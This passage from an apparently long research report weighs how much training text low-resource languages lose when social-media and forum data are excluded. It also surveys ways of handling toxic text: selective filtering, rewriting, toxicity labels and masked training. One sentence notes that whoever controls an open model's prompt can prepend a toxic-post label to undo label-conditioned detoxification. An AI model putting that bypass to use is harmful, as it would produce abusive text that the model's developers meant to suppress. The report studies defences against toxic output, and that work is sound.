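The Common Crawl figure probably overstates how much Cantonese there is. The language filter accepted pages labelled as Cantonese and pages labelled only as Chinese in traditional characters, which Hong Kong and Taiwan also use for written Chinese. Cheng and colleagues used a tool that separates Cantonese from written Chinese and searched every Common Crawl snapshot from 2013 to 2025. They left out LIHKG and Wikipedia, which they could get more reliably elsewhere, and found 477,298 different documents.

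Cheng and colleagues then had a language model grade the documents for educational quality and lasting information, and kept 31,505, with 42 million tokens. About 23 per cent of those tokens are questions and answers that another model wrote about the documents. That leaves roughly 33 million tokens of Cantonese that people wrote, about a tenth of what Jiang and colleagues got from LIHKG alone. The comparison somewhat understates how much usable Cantonese is on the web, since Cheng and colleagues applied a much stricter standard, and many of the documents they rejected would have been good enough to teach a model everyday Cantonese.

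The largest body of long Cantonese texts is web fiction. Cheng and colleagues collected 6,819 works with 134 million tokens, an average of nearly 20,000 each, and found no other source of continuous Cantonese text that long. Writers often publish these stories online without an editor, so a rule against all user-generated text could remove them too.

Platform text has its own gaps. More than half of what Jiang and colleagues took from the two sites consists of restaurant reviews, which contain plenty of Cantonese about food and service but little about medicine or law. The toxicity classifiers removed only about 1 per cent of the documents. That low rate is weak evidence that the text was polite, because the classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's mostly English comments and may not recognise Cantonese insults.

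### Luxembourgish and Swiss German

Luxembourgish has about 400,000 speakers, and Luxembourg's state, parliament and main broadcaster use it. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) calls it a "low research but high resource" language. Plum and colleagues collected 233 million tokens to train two small models.

| Source of the Luxembourgish text | Million tokens | Share |
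|---|---|---|
| Comments on the website of the broadcaster RTL | 77.7 | 33% |
| RTL news articles | 51.6 | 22% |
| Parliamentary speeches and debates | 23.5 | 10% |
| Chat rooms | 20.8 | 9% |
| Wikipedia | 11.2 | 5% |
| Radio interviews, podcasts, other web pages and dictionary examples | 48.6 | 21% |

Removing the comments and chat rooms would shrink the corpus by 42 per cent, to 135 million tokens, or about 340 per speaker. The remainder would still be far larger than the whole Sepedi corpus, although Sepedi has 15 times as many speakers in South Africa. It would also include interviews and podcasts, in which people talk fairly freely.

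How much text a developer loses depends on how the rule is worded. RTL's readers comment on a news site, so a developer who blocks Facebook, Reddit and X will keep all 77.7 million tokens, but a rule against all user-generated text would remove the largest source in the corpus. The comments are also a fairly mild case of unedited text, since a broadcaster has reasons to moderate what appears under its own articles.

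Swiss German depends more on informal writing because German-speaking Swiss people speak dialect in most situations but use Standard German for nearly all formal writing. *SwissGPC v1.0* (2025), which presents a collection of podcasts, notes that informal digital communication has led people to write the dialects more. There are also sources outside the platforms. For *Automatic Creation of Text Corpora for Low-Resource Languages from the Internet* (2019), Linder, Jungo and colleagues collected more than half a million sentences from freely available web pages, though some of those pages may be forums. Weibel's announcement, *Swiss German Dialect Corpus*, describes a collection of over 25 million words that anyone can search online, though this access may not include permission to train a model on the text.

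### Egyptian Arabic in two scripts

Arabic speakers similarly use Modern Standard Arabic for most formal writing but speak in dialects. For Egyptian Arabic, which has over 100 million speakers, Shang and colleagues got most of their text by transcribing speech. Their sources included 829 million words from 854,000 audio and video recordings and 439 million from the Egyptian part of FineWeb2. A collection of forum posts supplied 201 million words, and a mixture of social media, comments, lyrics and forums another 62 million. These sources total more than the 1.15 billion words in the finished corpus, so the team evidently trimmed some of them, and the final share of forum text is unknown.

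So forums were a useful source but not the main one. Transcripts also record the language as people speak it, which is what developers usually want from forums. For other dialects, comments have been more important. *ArabicDialectHub* (2026) describes an early collection of 52 million words of dialect-rich comments from news sites, as well as a newer corpus of 155 million tokens of Moroccan Arabic.

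Many people write Egyptian Arabic in Latin letters when they chat, using numerals for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks. Transcripts can't supply this text, because speech doesn't show how people spell, and newspapers and encyclopedias hardly use the script. Shang and colleagues wanted about a quarter of their training data in this script, so they used the language model Claude to convert 255 million words from Arabic script. The converted text is probably spelled more regularly than real messages, in which the same word may appear in several forms. Training a model on how Egyptians actually write in Latin letters therefore requires posts and messages.

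### Is it the only text online?

Every language counted here has some online text outside social media and forums. Certain ways of writing a language, such as Egyptian Arabic in Latin letters or the Roman Urdu of the previous section, come closest to existing online only on those platforms. A developer who leaves the platforms out can still train a model on Urdu or Egyptian Arabic, but the training data will contain little of the spelling that many of the model's users type.

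A weaker claim, that platforms hold the only informal text, fits Cantonese fairly well if web fiction counts as user-generated. It fits Luxembourgish and Egyptian Arabic less well because of their podcasts and other recordings. Developers can use those recordings only if they can transcribe them accurately, and speech recognition also needs training data. Jiang and colleagues decided against transcribing Cantonese recordings because they would have had to check the results.

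For many smaller languages, it is unclear whether platforms hold much text. The Nigerian Pidgin study with the Bible verses also used a set of 21,017 tweets in Pidgin and three other Nigerian languages. If the tweets average 20 words, the set has about 420,000 words across all four languages, fewer than the Pidgin Bible. Nairaland, a Nigerian forum, may be a larger source. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026) lists a copy with over 270,000 documents and about 230 million tokens among its Hausa resources, but does not break it down into Hausa, Pidgin and English. If a twentieth were Pidgin, the forum would add about 11.5 million tokens, many times the length of the Pidgin Bible.

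The same survey finds about 40 times as much text in Hausa as in Fongbe, a language of Benin. Even outside the platforms, some Fongbe web text has terms of use that forbid training language models on it. When a language has so little text, a small forum can add a lot. The isiNdebele corpus has about 800,000 training tokens, so 10,000 forum posts of 80 tokens each would double it, though there may be no open forum with that many posts in isiNdebele.

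Much everyday writing was never available to most developers. Common Crawl's software can't enter WhatsApp chats or closed Facebook groups, where people write to friends and relatives, and the large platforms have also restricted access to many of their public posts. An exclusion rule therefore removes only text that crawlers can reach, such as open forums, review sites and comments under news articles. Cantonese and Luxembourgish would lose a great deal of text, because their speakers have used such sites for years, but a language whose speakers write mainly in private messages may lose almost none.

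## What does the loss cost models in these languages?

A developer who leaves out a forum can still train a model for just as long by repeating the remaining text. The exclusion hurts the model only if repeated text is less useful than new text. Several teams have measured, mostly for English text, how quickly text becomes less useful with repetition. There is less evidence on what informal text in particular adds, and most of it comes from models that classify text rather than generate it.

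### Repeating the text that is left

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models on English web text, some for a single pass over their corpus and others for hundreds. They assumed that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, and estimated this fraction from 182 of the runs. It came to about 6 per cent. Adding up the shrinking values of all the passes gives, approximately,

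effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant that the team estimated at 15.4. When R is small, the result is close to the number of tokens the model reads. As R grows, it approaches U × (1 + R*), so no amount of repetition can make a corpus worth more than about 16.4 times its size.

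Suppose a language has 100 million tokens of clean text, and a forum would add another 150 million. Muennighoff and colleagues report that filtering one web corpus leaves roughly 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian.

| Tokens read in training | Passes, clean text only | Effective tokens, clean text only | Passes, with the forum | Effective tokens, with the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
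| 1 billion | 10 | 0.78 billion | 4 | 0.93 billion |
| 4 billion | 40 | 1.52 billion | 16 | 2.65 billion |
| No limit | – | 1.64 billion | – | 4.10 billion |

The forum text adds about a fifth to the effective data with the smaller training budget. It adds about three quarters with the larger one, because the clean text is then almost used up.

The same study also estimates what this does to a model's predictions. The part of the loss that depends on data is

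1488 / (effective tokens)^0.353.

For a model of a given size, including the forum text lowers the loss by about 0.07 with the smaller budget and 0.15 with the larger. This raises the typical probability the model gives to the right next token by about 7 and 17 per cent respectively. The gain is noticeable, but it doesn't show how much better the model would be at answering a question or writing a letter.

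Leaving out social-media and forum text does less harm in a language with more text, because models need fewer repetitions of what remains, and the first few repetitions are nearly as good as new text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

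Removing comments and chat rooms shrinks the Luxembourgish corpus from 233 to 135 million tokens, which matters more the longer a model is trained. By the formula, a developer who trains on 540 million tokens, or four passes over the smaller corpus, loses about 5 per cent of the effective data. With ten times as much training, the loss is about 31 per cent.

### How good does the forum text have to be?

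The table is based on the assumption that a forum token is as useful as any other. We can also use the formula to calculate how much less useful forum tokens could be before they stopped helping.

With the forum in the corpus and a budget of 1 billion tokens, the model trains on the clean text four times instead of ten. Four passes over the clean text are worth 0.37 billion tokens and ten would have been worth 0.78 billion, so the forum has to make up the difference of 0.41 billion. Forum text as good as the clean text would add 0.56 billion, so its tokens need to be worth at least 73 per cent as much as clean ones. With a budget of 4 billion tokens, they need to be worth only 29 per cent as much.

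So a developer who trains a model for longer can improve its predictions with text from worse forums. This fits Mohri and colleagues' finding that filtering helps most when computing power is limited. But this reasoning treats quality as a single number, and a text can be useful for one purpose and useless for another.

### Newer measurements of repetition

The formula may be too generous to repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared models trained on repeated text with models that read only new text. For each one, they worked out how much new text would have given the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth 87 to 102 per cent of a new one. But the average value of all repeated tokens fell to a half after about

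2.7 × (tokens read / parameters)^0.24

passes. For a model with 100 million parameters that reads 1 billion tokens, this is 4.7 passes. Ten passes over the clean text would then be worth less than 0.55 billion tokens, not 0.78 billion. Four passes over the larger corpus would still be worth more than 0.62 billion, so the forum would help.

Muennighoff and colleagues' formula also assumes that extra passes never make a model worse, but in Chai and Xiong's experiments they sometimes did. When the web corpus had 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, models did best after four or six passes and then got worse, although twelve passes were still better than one. A 100-million-parameter model with 250 million tokens has the same ratio, so the sixteen passes in the second row of the table would probably be too many.

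A larger model doesn't make up for the lost text. On a fixed corpus of 1 billion tokens, models with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 passes over the data, and those with 2 billion parameters did best after fewer than 4.

The two studies differ on how much a developer can gain by training repeatedly on a small corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues got their best results on 100 million tokens with roughly 20 to 60 passes and a model many times larger than usually recommended. The difference may be partly because Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, a common technique that keeps a model from fitting its training text too closely and makes repetition less harmful. In both studies, new text becomes more valuable as the number of passes rises.

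### Help from other languages

Both studies used English text, so their constants may not hold for Amharic or Khmer. In *ATLAS* (2025), Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues ran 774 training experiments in many languages and fitted separate curves for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. The curves were nearly parallel, so extra text improved the models at a similar rate in each language. For Hindi and Swahili, the gains shrank after the text had been repeated many times. The general shape of the formula therefore seems to carry over to other languages.

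The bigger difference is that developers rarely train a model on a small language alone. The team's formula also counts text in other languages as effective data, but gives it less weight. If this text adds 1 billion effective tokens in the first example, the model with the smaller training budget has 1.78 billion effective tokens without the forum and 1.93 billion with it. The forum then adds 8 per cent instead of 19.

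Some languages get less of this help than others. English was among the five most useful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but Urdu and Pashto did worse when trained alongside any other language the team considered. Text in other languages also can't replace everything in a forum. A model can learn from English text that Paris is in France, but not how Tigrinya speakers spell their language in Latin letters.

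### Wikipedia and books in Pashto

For some purposes, a small amount of edited text helps a model more than a large amount of web text. *PashtoCorp* tests this with XLM-R, an existing multilingual model that, like BERT, learns by guessing hidden words in a text. Developers mostly use such models to classify or label text rather than write it. *PashtoCorp* trains XLM-R further on Pashto several times, leaving out a different group of sources each time, and then measures how well it finds the names of people, places and organisations. The results are F1 scores, where 100 is perfect.

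| Source left out | Share of documents | Perplexity (lower is better) | F1 score for finding names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.06 | 19.6 |
| Web crawl | 51% | 6.58 | 18.9 |
| Radio news | 38% | 6.20 | 13.0 |
| Afghan news sites | 5% | 6.31 | 21.5 |
| Wikipedia | 0.7% | 6.41 | 10.3 |
| Books and reports | 0.6% | 6.38 | 12.9 |

Leaving out Wikipedia nearly halved the score for finding names, while leaving out the whole web crawl hardly changed it. The books and reports contained 2.2 million word forms found nowhere else in the corpus, 35 per cent of its vocabulary.

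These results are imprecise because the author ran each version once and tested it on only 100 sentences. In five runs of the original model, the score had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so the apparent gain from leaving out Afghan news may well be chance. The model with all the sources also trained for 750 steps, while the others trained for only 400, which could explain some of the increase in perplexity.

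The drop without Wikipedia is large enough to take seriously, but the test favours Wikipedia. It covers the kind of names common in encyclopedias, and its text overlaps with the corpus. The web crawl did little for names but mattered most for predicting ordinary Pashto. The corpus contained no conversational social media, so the experiment can't show what such text would have added.

### When less text is better

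Daðason's *Language Representation Models for Low- and Medium-Resource Languages* (2025) found that models in smaller languages can improve even when most of their training text is removed. Filtering web text in Icelandic, Estonian, Basque, Galician, Nepali and Tajik removed between 34 and 76 per cent of the words, depending on the language. Small models trained on the remaining text scored 0.66 points higher on average, and no language had a lower average score.

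Much of the removed text was unusable. More than half of the documents in the Tajik corpus were mostly in Uzbek, and over a third of those in the Nepali corpus were mostly in Chinese. Tajik and Nepali had the largest gains, at about 1.5 and 1.3 points. Galician gained 0.4 points after its corpus lost 45 per cent of its words, including text from many book-database pages with broken computer code.

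The formula for repeated text doesn't apply to such cases because it assumes that the missing text was as good as the rest. Losing a Tajik forum written in Tajik is different from losing about 700,000 mislabelled documents in Uzbek. Daðason's results support cleaning a corpus and show that its size can be a poor guide to how much a model will learn from it.

These results provide little evidence about informal language. The tests covered tasks such as labelling parts of speech, finding names and working out sentence structure, usually in edited text, so a model could get worse at understanding slang without scoring lower. The filter also favoured documents that resembled curated text, contained many common words and had few unusual spellings, so it may have removed good forum posts along with the noise.

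### Models trained on posts

If models learn something from posts that they don't learn from edited text, those trained on posts should do better on informal writing. The Arabic model MARBERT is one of the largest attempts to train on posts. Its developers used a billion tweets, or 15.6 billion tokens, according to *AlexU-AIC at Arabic Hate Speech 2022* (2022). That is several times as much text as Nile-Chat's Egyptian Arabic corpus, though the tweets cover many dialects and Modern Standard Arabic.

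The tweets used to train MARBERT average only about 16 tokens. BERT's training included judging whether one sentence follows another, but MARBERT's developers dropped this task because tweets are too short for it. A very large corpus of tweets can therefore still teach a model little about how longer texts fit together. The developers later added other datasets for a second version. MARBERT remains in use for informal Arabic, as in *Spam and Sentiment Detection in Arabic Tweets Using MARBERT Model* (2026), but that doesn't show how much of its ability comes from training on tweets in particular rather than from the amount of text.

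For African languages, *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) cites AfroXLMR-Social, whose developers adapted an existing model to social media in 19 languages. This raised F1 scores by 1 to 30 per cent, a range so wide that the average developer can't expect a 30 per cent gain. The benefit may depend on how well the original model handled the language and how much text was available.

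Dang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with forums. They collected web pages in English, German, Spanish and Vietnamese whose addresses contained words such as "forum", "thread" or "reply", and kept those that websites had marked as discussions or comments. They trained BERT further on 2.78 million of these texts, about 136 million tokens, then fine-tuned it on labelled examples of hate speech. The table compares the resulting model's average F1 scores on 16 test sets with those of plain BERT and HateBERT, the model trained on posts from banned subreddits.

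| Examples used for fine-tuning | Plain BERT | HateBERT | BERT trained further on forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven labelled datasets | 71.6 | 70.7 | 73.1 |
| The same, plus 46,000 forum texts labelled by a language model | 75.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 |
| Sixteen labelled datasets | 81.5 | 79.9 | 82.1 |

The forum text improved scores by 0.5 to 1.5 points over plain BERT, less than the 3 per cent Dang and colleagues give in their summary. It helped most when there were few labelled examples, as is usual in a low-resource language. On the Vietnamese test, the score rose from 72.2 to 74.0 with seven datasets, although Vietnamese made up less than 7 per cent of the forum texts.

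HateBERT's results suggest that a model doesn't need large amounts of abusive text in its training data to recognise abuse. After fine-tuning on English examples, HateBERT scored 86.1 on the English tests, plain BERT 86.6 and the version trained on ordinary English forums 86.9. The differences are small, but they don't support the idea that the most abusive posts are the most useful.

Dang and colleagues had four language models judge whether 240,647 of the forum texts were hateful, and combined their verdicts in three ways. Depending on the method, the models labelled between 1.3 and 2.0 per cent as hateful. Dropping these forums would therefore remove roughly 50 to 75 other texts for each hateful one. Nearly all of the texts were in English or German, so the share could be quite different in other languages.

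The experiment had no version of BERT trained on the same amount of news, so some of the improvement may simply come from training on more text in these languages. The Pashto study partly addresses this problem. It tested XLM-R on offensive social-media posts before and after training it on a corpus without social media, and the score went from 94.1 to 94.0. More Pashto text didn't help when it was the wrong kind, though a starting score of 94 left little room for improvement. The posts contained 3,651 word forms missing from the corpus, including colloquial words, informal verb forms and unusual spellings.

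None of these experiments trains the same text-generating model in a low-resource language with and without platform text and then measures both its abilities and toxicity. Experiments with BERT and similar models can test whether a model understands a post, but they can't show whether a chatbot trained on posts would write more naturally, mix languages unasked or insult its users.

### Detecting abuse in Tigrinya

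Moderators could lose more than other users when a model has never seen social-media or forum text, because their tools need to understand what people post. In *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings*, Gaim, Song and colleagues (2025) tested models for detecting abuse in Tigrinya, which has about 10 million speakers, mainly in Eritrea and Ethiopia. Nine native speakers labelled 13,717 YouTube comments. The team fine-tuned several small models on 12,317 of them and gave larger models instructions, either alone or with a few labelled comments. The test had 450 abusive and 450 harmless comments, so random guessing would score about 50 out of 100.

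| Model | Earlier training | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| TiRoBERTa (125 million parameters) | Tigrinya only | 86.7 |
| AfroXLMR (560 million) | 76 African languages | 85.2 |
| AfriBERTa (112 million) | 11 African languages | 83.4 |
| XLM-R (279 million) | 100 languages | 81.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, with examples | General | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | General | 72.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, without examples | General | 59.2 |

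TiRoBERTa beat the best large model by 7.4 points, a gap too large to be explained by which 900 comments were chosen. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 dates from February 2025 and the version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they may have closed the gap.

The small and large models were also used differently. The small ones learned from thousands of labelled comments, while the large ones saw a few at most. Those few raised Claude's score by 20 points, so some of the large models' errors were probably due to missing information about what the annotators counted as abuse, rather than to weak Tigrinya. GPT-4o's score also rose, from 71.1 to 74.7, when it was given the title and a description of the video with each comment, but no labelled examples.

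These results show that labelled platform text is valuable for fine-tuning, but not that a model needs posts in its pretraining corpus. In *Detection of Somali-written Fake News and Toxic Messages on the Social Media*, Mohamed, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) report that AfriBERTa came within 3.3 points of the best model, even though its pretraining text came mainly from BBC News.

AfriBERTa did even better in Mohamed and colleagues' own tests. They fine-tuned several models on Somali Facebook comments and measured how often each correctly labelled a comment as toxic or harmless. Their new Somali model, SomBERTa, was right 84.0 per cent of the time and AfriBERTa 83.3 per cent, which would be a difference of about four comments in a test set of 600. Mohamed and colleagues mention social-media content in SomBERTa's pretraining corpus, but the sources they list are books, news, web text and research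 collections. So neither model clearly learned from social-media posts in pretraining, yet both learned to recognise toxic comments fairly well.

A model pretrained without posts but later fine-tuned on labelled ones may therefore lose only a point or two in detecting abuse. The models trained on filtered C4 lost about as much at most thresholds, and more only when the filter was very strict. The loss is likely to be larger for a team that has no labelled comments and uses a general model on posts without further training.

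The Tigrinya data suggest that the test scores are too optimistic for real use. About 64 per cent of the comments that Gaim and colleagues collected contained Latin letters, in spellings users improvised, but only 30 per cent of the labelled set was in Latin or mixed script. A model that is good at the traditional Ge'ez script could do well on this set and still miss much of the abuse on YouTube.

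In a random sample of the Tigrinya YouTube comments, 14.3 per cent were abusive. The share was 65.2 per cent among comments the team found by searching for words related to insults, politics, religion and similar subjects, which it did to collect enough abusive examples. The random-sample figure is far above the 1 to 2 per cent of hateful texts in Dang and colleagues' forums, though "abusive" is a broader category than "hateful". This makes worries about raw Tigrinya YouTube comments more reasonable than worries about many other sources.

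It also makes a good detector more useful. If TiRoBERTa misclassified 13.3 per cent of both abusive and harmless comments, then out of 1,000 random comments it would remove 124 of the 143 abusive ones and wrongly remove 114 harmless ones. Of the 762 comments left, 19 would be abusive, or 2.5 per cent. Building such a filter requires collecting and labelling platform text, so many languages lack a reliable filter partly because they lack the text.

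### Keeping up with new insults

A detector also needs recent posts, because people change how they express hostility. A Swahili specialist interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* gave an example from Kenya. Around the 2007–08 election, people spread hatred with the word "madoadoa", which means "spots". By the 2022 election, they were using phrases from a popular song, including "sipangwi", which means "I am not told what to do". A detector trained on the earlier posts would be unlikely to flag the later ones, and a dictionary or news archive would give only the literal meaning.

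The researcher had neither the old posts nor the new ones to study this change. Some other researchers had given up studying online abuse in their regions because they couldn't get the data. The rest collected posts by hand, ran surveys or asked people to donate WhatsApp messages. These methods took a long time and often produced too little text to train a model.

Their problem came from restricted access, and adding a forum to a general model's pretraining corpus wouldn't solve it, because the corpus stops at a certain date and new insults keep appearing. But a model trained on many ordinary Swahili posts would at least have learned how people use these phrases when they aren't insulting anyone, which a moderator needs to know before deleting a song lyric that contains one.

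## What can a developer do instead of dropping the whole source?

A developer who wants a forum's everyday language without its abuse can keep only its better parts, rewrite the posts, or keep the bad posts but change what the model learns from them. Other options are to correct the model after training or to replace the forum with different text. Researchers have tested all of these, mostly in English. Nearly every method needs a tool that works in the forum's language, such as a toxicity classifier, a translator or a model that can rewrite text, and many low-resource languages lack such tools.

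### Choosing communities within a platform

Sites without editors differ greatly in how much abuse they contain. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, split a corpus of 339 billion tokens into 2,000-token pieces and scored each with Perspective API. About 4 per cent of the pieces scored 0.5 or more. The share was below 1 per cent for both Wikipedia and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and highest, at 18 per cent, for a collection of books. These figures are easier to compare than most because all the pieces were the same length. They suggest that a rule against all forums would drop one of the cleanest sources in the corpus.

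Communities on the same platform also differ, so a developer can select among them. In *FLEXOLMO*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) started from the same Reddit archive as Dolma and joined each post to its highest-scoring direct reply. They removed posts that were marked as adult, came from likely bots, or contained images or video, along with everything from the 26,123 banned or adult subreddits that Dolma also excludes. They then searched the rest with questions adapted from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and recorded which subreddits the top five results came from. They kept 151 subreddits, each with at least 20 different results in one subject category or at least 100 overall.

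This method selects for exam knowledge. A subreddit for chemistry questions would do well, while one where tenants complain about their landlords would probably be removed, even if it was polite. A developer who wants informal writing needs another criterion.

If a language has a single forum with 30 boards, speakers can read a random sample of 50 posts from each board. If a fifth of a board's posts are abusive, its sample will contain two or fewer abusive posts only about once in 800 tries, so reading 1,500 posts would be enough to find the worst boards. This takes a few days and no software, but it helps only if the abuse is concentrated in some of the boards.

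### Rewriting posts

Shi and colleagues next had the language model GPT-4o mini rewrite the posts as multiple-choice questions with answers in seven formats. To test this, they continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of web text and Reddit text. The model answered 62 per cent of MMLU questions correctly when the Reddit text was the filtered posts, and 66 per cent when it was the rewritten ones. Its average score on nine other multiple-choice tests rose from 74 to 76 per cent.

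*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach for a larger model. Rewritten Reddit posts supplied 5.9 billion of the 100 billion tokens in the model's midtraining, a short stage on selected text after the main pretraining. In a trial with 10 billion tokens, replacing half of the web text with rewritten Reddit posts raised the MMLU score by 3 points.

Part of these gains probably comes from practice with the test format, because Shi and colleagues used MMLU questions to choose the subreddits and modelled their seven formats on MMLU. Machine-written text does not always help. Ettinger and colleagues also tried five kinds from a collection called Nemotron, and four did worse than ordinary web text. The exception was again the kind made up of questions with answers.

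For a low-resource language, this kind of rewriting would remove much of what makes posts useful. The prompt limited GPT-4o mini to academic questions, so slang, improvised spelling and sentences that mix languages would be lost. A post such as "Kesho tuna meeting saa tatu" contains no academic fact and would presumably produce no questions.

A gentler method is to remove the abuse from a post and keep the rest. In *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) asked models to write neutral versions of toxic comments in 15 languages, with or without a list of the toxic words in each comment. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine how harmless the new version is, how much of the meaning it keeps, and how closely it matches a version written by a human. The team fine-tuned Aya-101, an open multilingual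 model, on examples in nine languages, which did not include Tatar or Hindi in Latin letters.

| Language | Entries in the word list | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini with toxic words listed | Fine-tuned Aya-101 with toxic words listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,390 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Ukrainian | 7,360 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Arabic | 430 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Amharic | 245 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
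| Hindi | 133 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 209 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Tatar | 15,600 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Chinese | 3,840 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The scores are rough, as one output that differed from the human version only by a capital letter and a full stop scored almost zero. GPT-4.1-mini also dates from 2025, and newer models probably do better. Still, the low scores for Hindi in Latin letters suggest that rewriting may fail on the non-standard writing that developers most need from forums.

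Averaged over all 15 languages, listing the toxic words lowered the harmlessness score of GPT-4.1-mini's versions from 0.82 to 0.74 but raised their similarity in meaning to the original from 0.74 to 0.85. The overall score rose because the model changed less of the text. Listing the words therefore suits a developer who cares more about preserving the dialect than removing the abuse.

Rewriting can also change text that was never abusive. Maini and colleagues' rewriting model turned a web page's short, factual caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The new version gives more context, but in a quite different voice. If a model rewrote a whole forum this way, the corpus would be mostly in that model's style.

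### Labelling toxic text and keeping it

Prabhumoye and colleagues left the toxic text unchanged but added labels to it. In the more successful of their two methods, they put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before 90 per cent of the pieces that scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. They put the opposite label before 90 per cent of those that scored below 0.1 and left the rest unlabelled. The other method used a number instead of a sentence. When someone uses the trained model, the developer puts the non-toxic label before the prompt.

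The models had up to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained from scratch. The sentence labels reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation by 61 per cent, to 0.14. Replacing the toxic pieces with clean ones reduced it by only 17 per cent. Models trained with the labels did as well on general tests as models trained without them, and were slightly better at detecting offensive text.

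Most of the benefit depended on the label in the prompt. Without it, the reduction shrank by about 54 percentage points to roughly 7 per cent, less than the filter achieved. Anyone who controls the prompt of an open model can also write "This is a toxic post" and get the opposite result.

Maini and colleagues, who tagged unsafe text, relied less on the prompt. While the model writes, software steers it away from continuations likely to be followed by the tag. They report that if the tag is added only in fine-tuning, even harmless later fine-tuning breaks the association between the tag and unsafe text. A developer who releases a model for others to adapt would therefore have to add the tags during pretraining.

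### Reading abuse without learning to write it

In ordinary training, the model learns to predict every token, including the insults. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, let the model read the insults without rewarding it for predicting them. If p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, the loss for that token is

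- −log p for an ordinary token,
- 0 for a toxic token, in the masked version of the method,
- −log(1 − p) for a toxic token, in the penalised version.

Suppose a thread contains an insult followed by "and the moderators banned him". The masked version doesn't train the model to produce the insult, but does train it to predict "banned", which is easier if the model represents what the insult means. The penalised version also makes the insult less likely. If the model gives the insult a probability of 0.2, the loss is 0.22, and training lowers the loss by lowering that probability.

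Wang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter English model, already near the end of its pretraining, on a further 4 billion tokens. About 5 per cent of these came from Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. Of the 212 million tokens in these documents, 97 million were in sentences that the classifier scored as almost certainly harmless and only 34 million in sentences scored as definitely toxic. Deleting whole documents would therefore have removed nearly three harmless tokens for every definitely toxic one.

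The researchers ran each version three times. Normal training on the posts made the model much more toxic. Both the masked and the penalised models wrote less toxic text than the normally trained one, and simple classifiers trained on their internal activations recognised toxic comments better. Training only on the harmless sentences did not improve recognition, so the model had learned something from the toxic ones. The advantage remained after a round of fine-tuning on instructions.

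The masked model also predicted ordinary Reddit posts best, with a perplexity of 17.1, compared with 17.9 for the penalised model and 18.8 for the model without the added Reddit text. The penalty seems to have made the model slightly less likely to produce Reddit's style in general. Masking is the better choice for a developer who wants the informal language, especially if the classifier makes many mistakes. When the classifier wrongly flags a harmless post, masking still lets the model use it as context for later posts, whereas a penalty teaches the model to avoid the post's wording.

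A developer could also mask code-switched sentences, which might let the model learn to understand them without learning to write them. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and if most of a forum's text is code-switched, little would remain for the model to predict.

Coalson and colleagues, whose penalty reduced toxicity far more than filtering did, find the harmful tokens by estimating how much training on each one makes a set of known toxic continuations more likely, then subtracting its effect on harmless continuations. They penalise roughly the top 2 per cent. Targeting single tokens matters, because when they scored whole documents with a simpler version of this method and deleted the highest-scoring half of the corpus, toxicity fell by only about a third.

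With a billion-parameter model, the team's estimates for a billion tokens took 145 hours on one graphics processor. A much smaller model and faster calculations cut the time to 7.5 hours, and the small model's choices worked about as well. At that rate, a corpus of 50 million tokens would take less than half an hour. The obstacle for a small language is building a reference set, because the team used about 10,000 toxic examples in English.

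### A part of the model that can be switched off

Shi and colleagues' model also keeps Reddit in a separate module. They first train a model on public web text and freeze it. They then add a copy of some of its parts and train only the copy on Reddit, alongside the frozen original, so that the two learn to work together. They do the same for news, code and other sources. In the finished model, a router selects the modules to use for each token. A developer can delete the Reddit module to remove everything the model learned from that data.

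A company could therefore use the module for moderation and switch it off in a public chatbot, as Shi and colleagues suggest for toxic text. It could also remove the module if it lost the right to use the posts. But their Reddit module was trained on 9.9 billion tokens, and there is no comparable test with a few million. If most of a language's informal text comes from the forum, switching off the module also removes most of what the model has learned about informal writing in that language.

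### Filtering with a classifier for the language

Masking, labelling and document filtering all depend on recognising toxic text. Perspective, a toxicity classifier, closes at the end of 2026, so developers will need replacements even for the 18 languages it covers.

One replacement is to have a large language model grade a sample of documents, then train a smaller model on those grades. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* applies this method to Hindi. The team used Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters, to grade 320,000 documents for toxicity and educational value on five-level scales. They then trained a small Hindi model to predict these grades and used it to score the rest of the corpus, about 83 million documents, with much less computation. They set aside the 498,892 documents with a toxicity grade of 4 or 5, which made up only 0.6 per cent of the documents and 1.7 per cent of the tokens,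 and published them separately for research.

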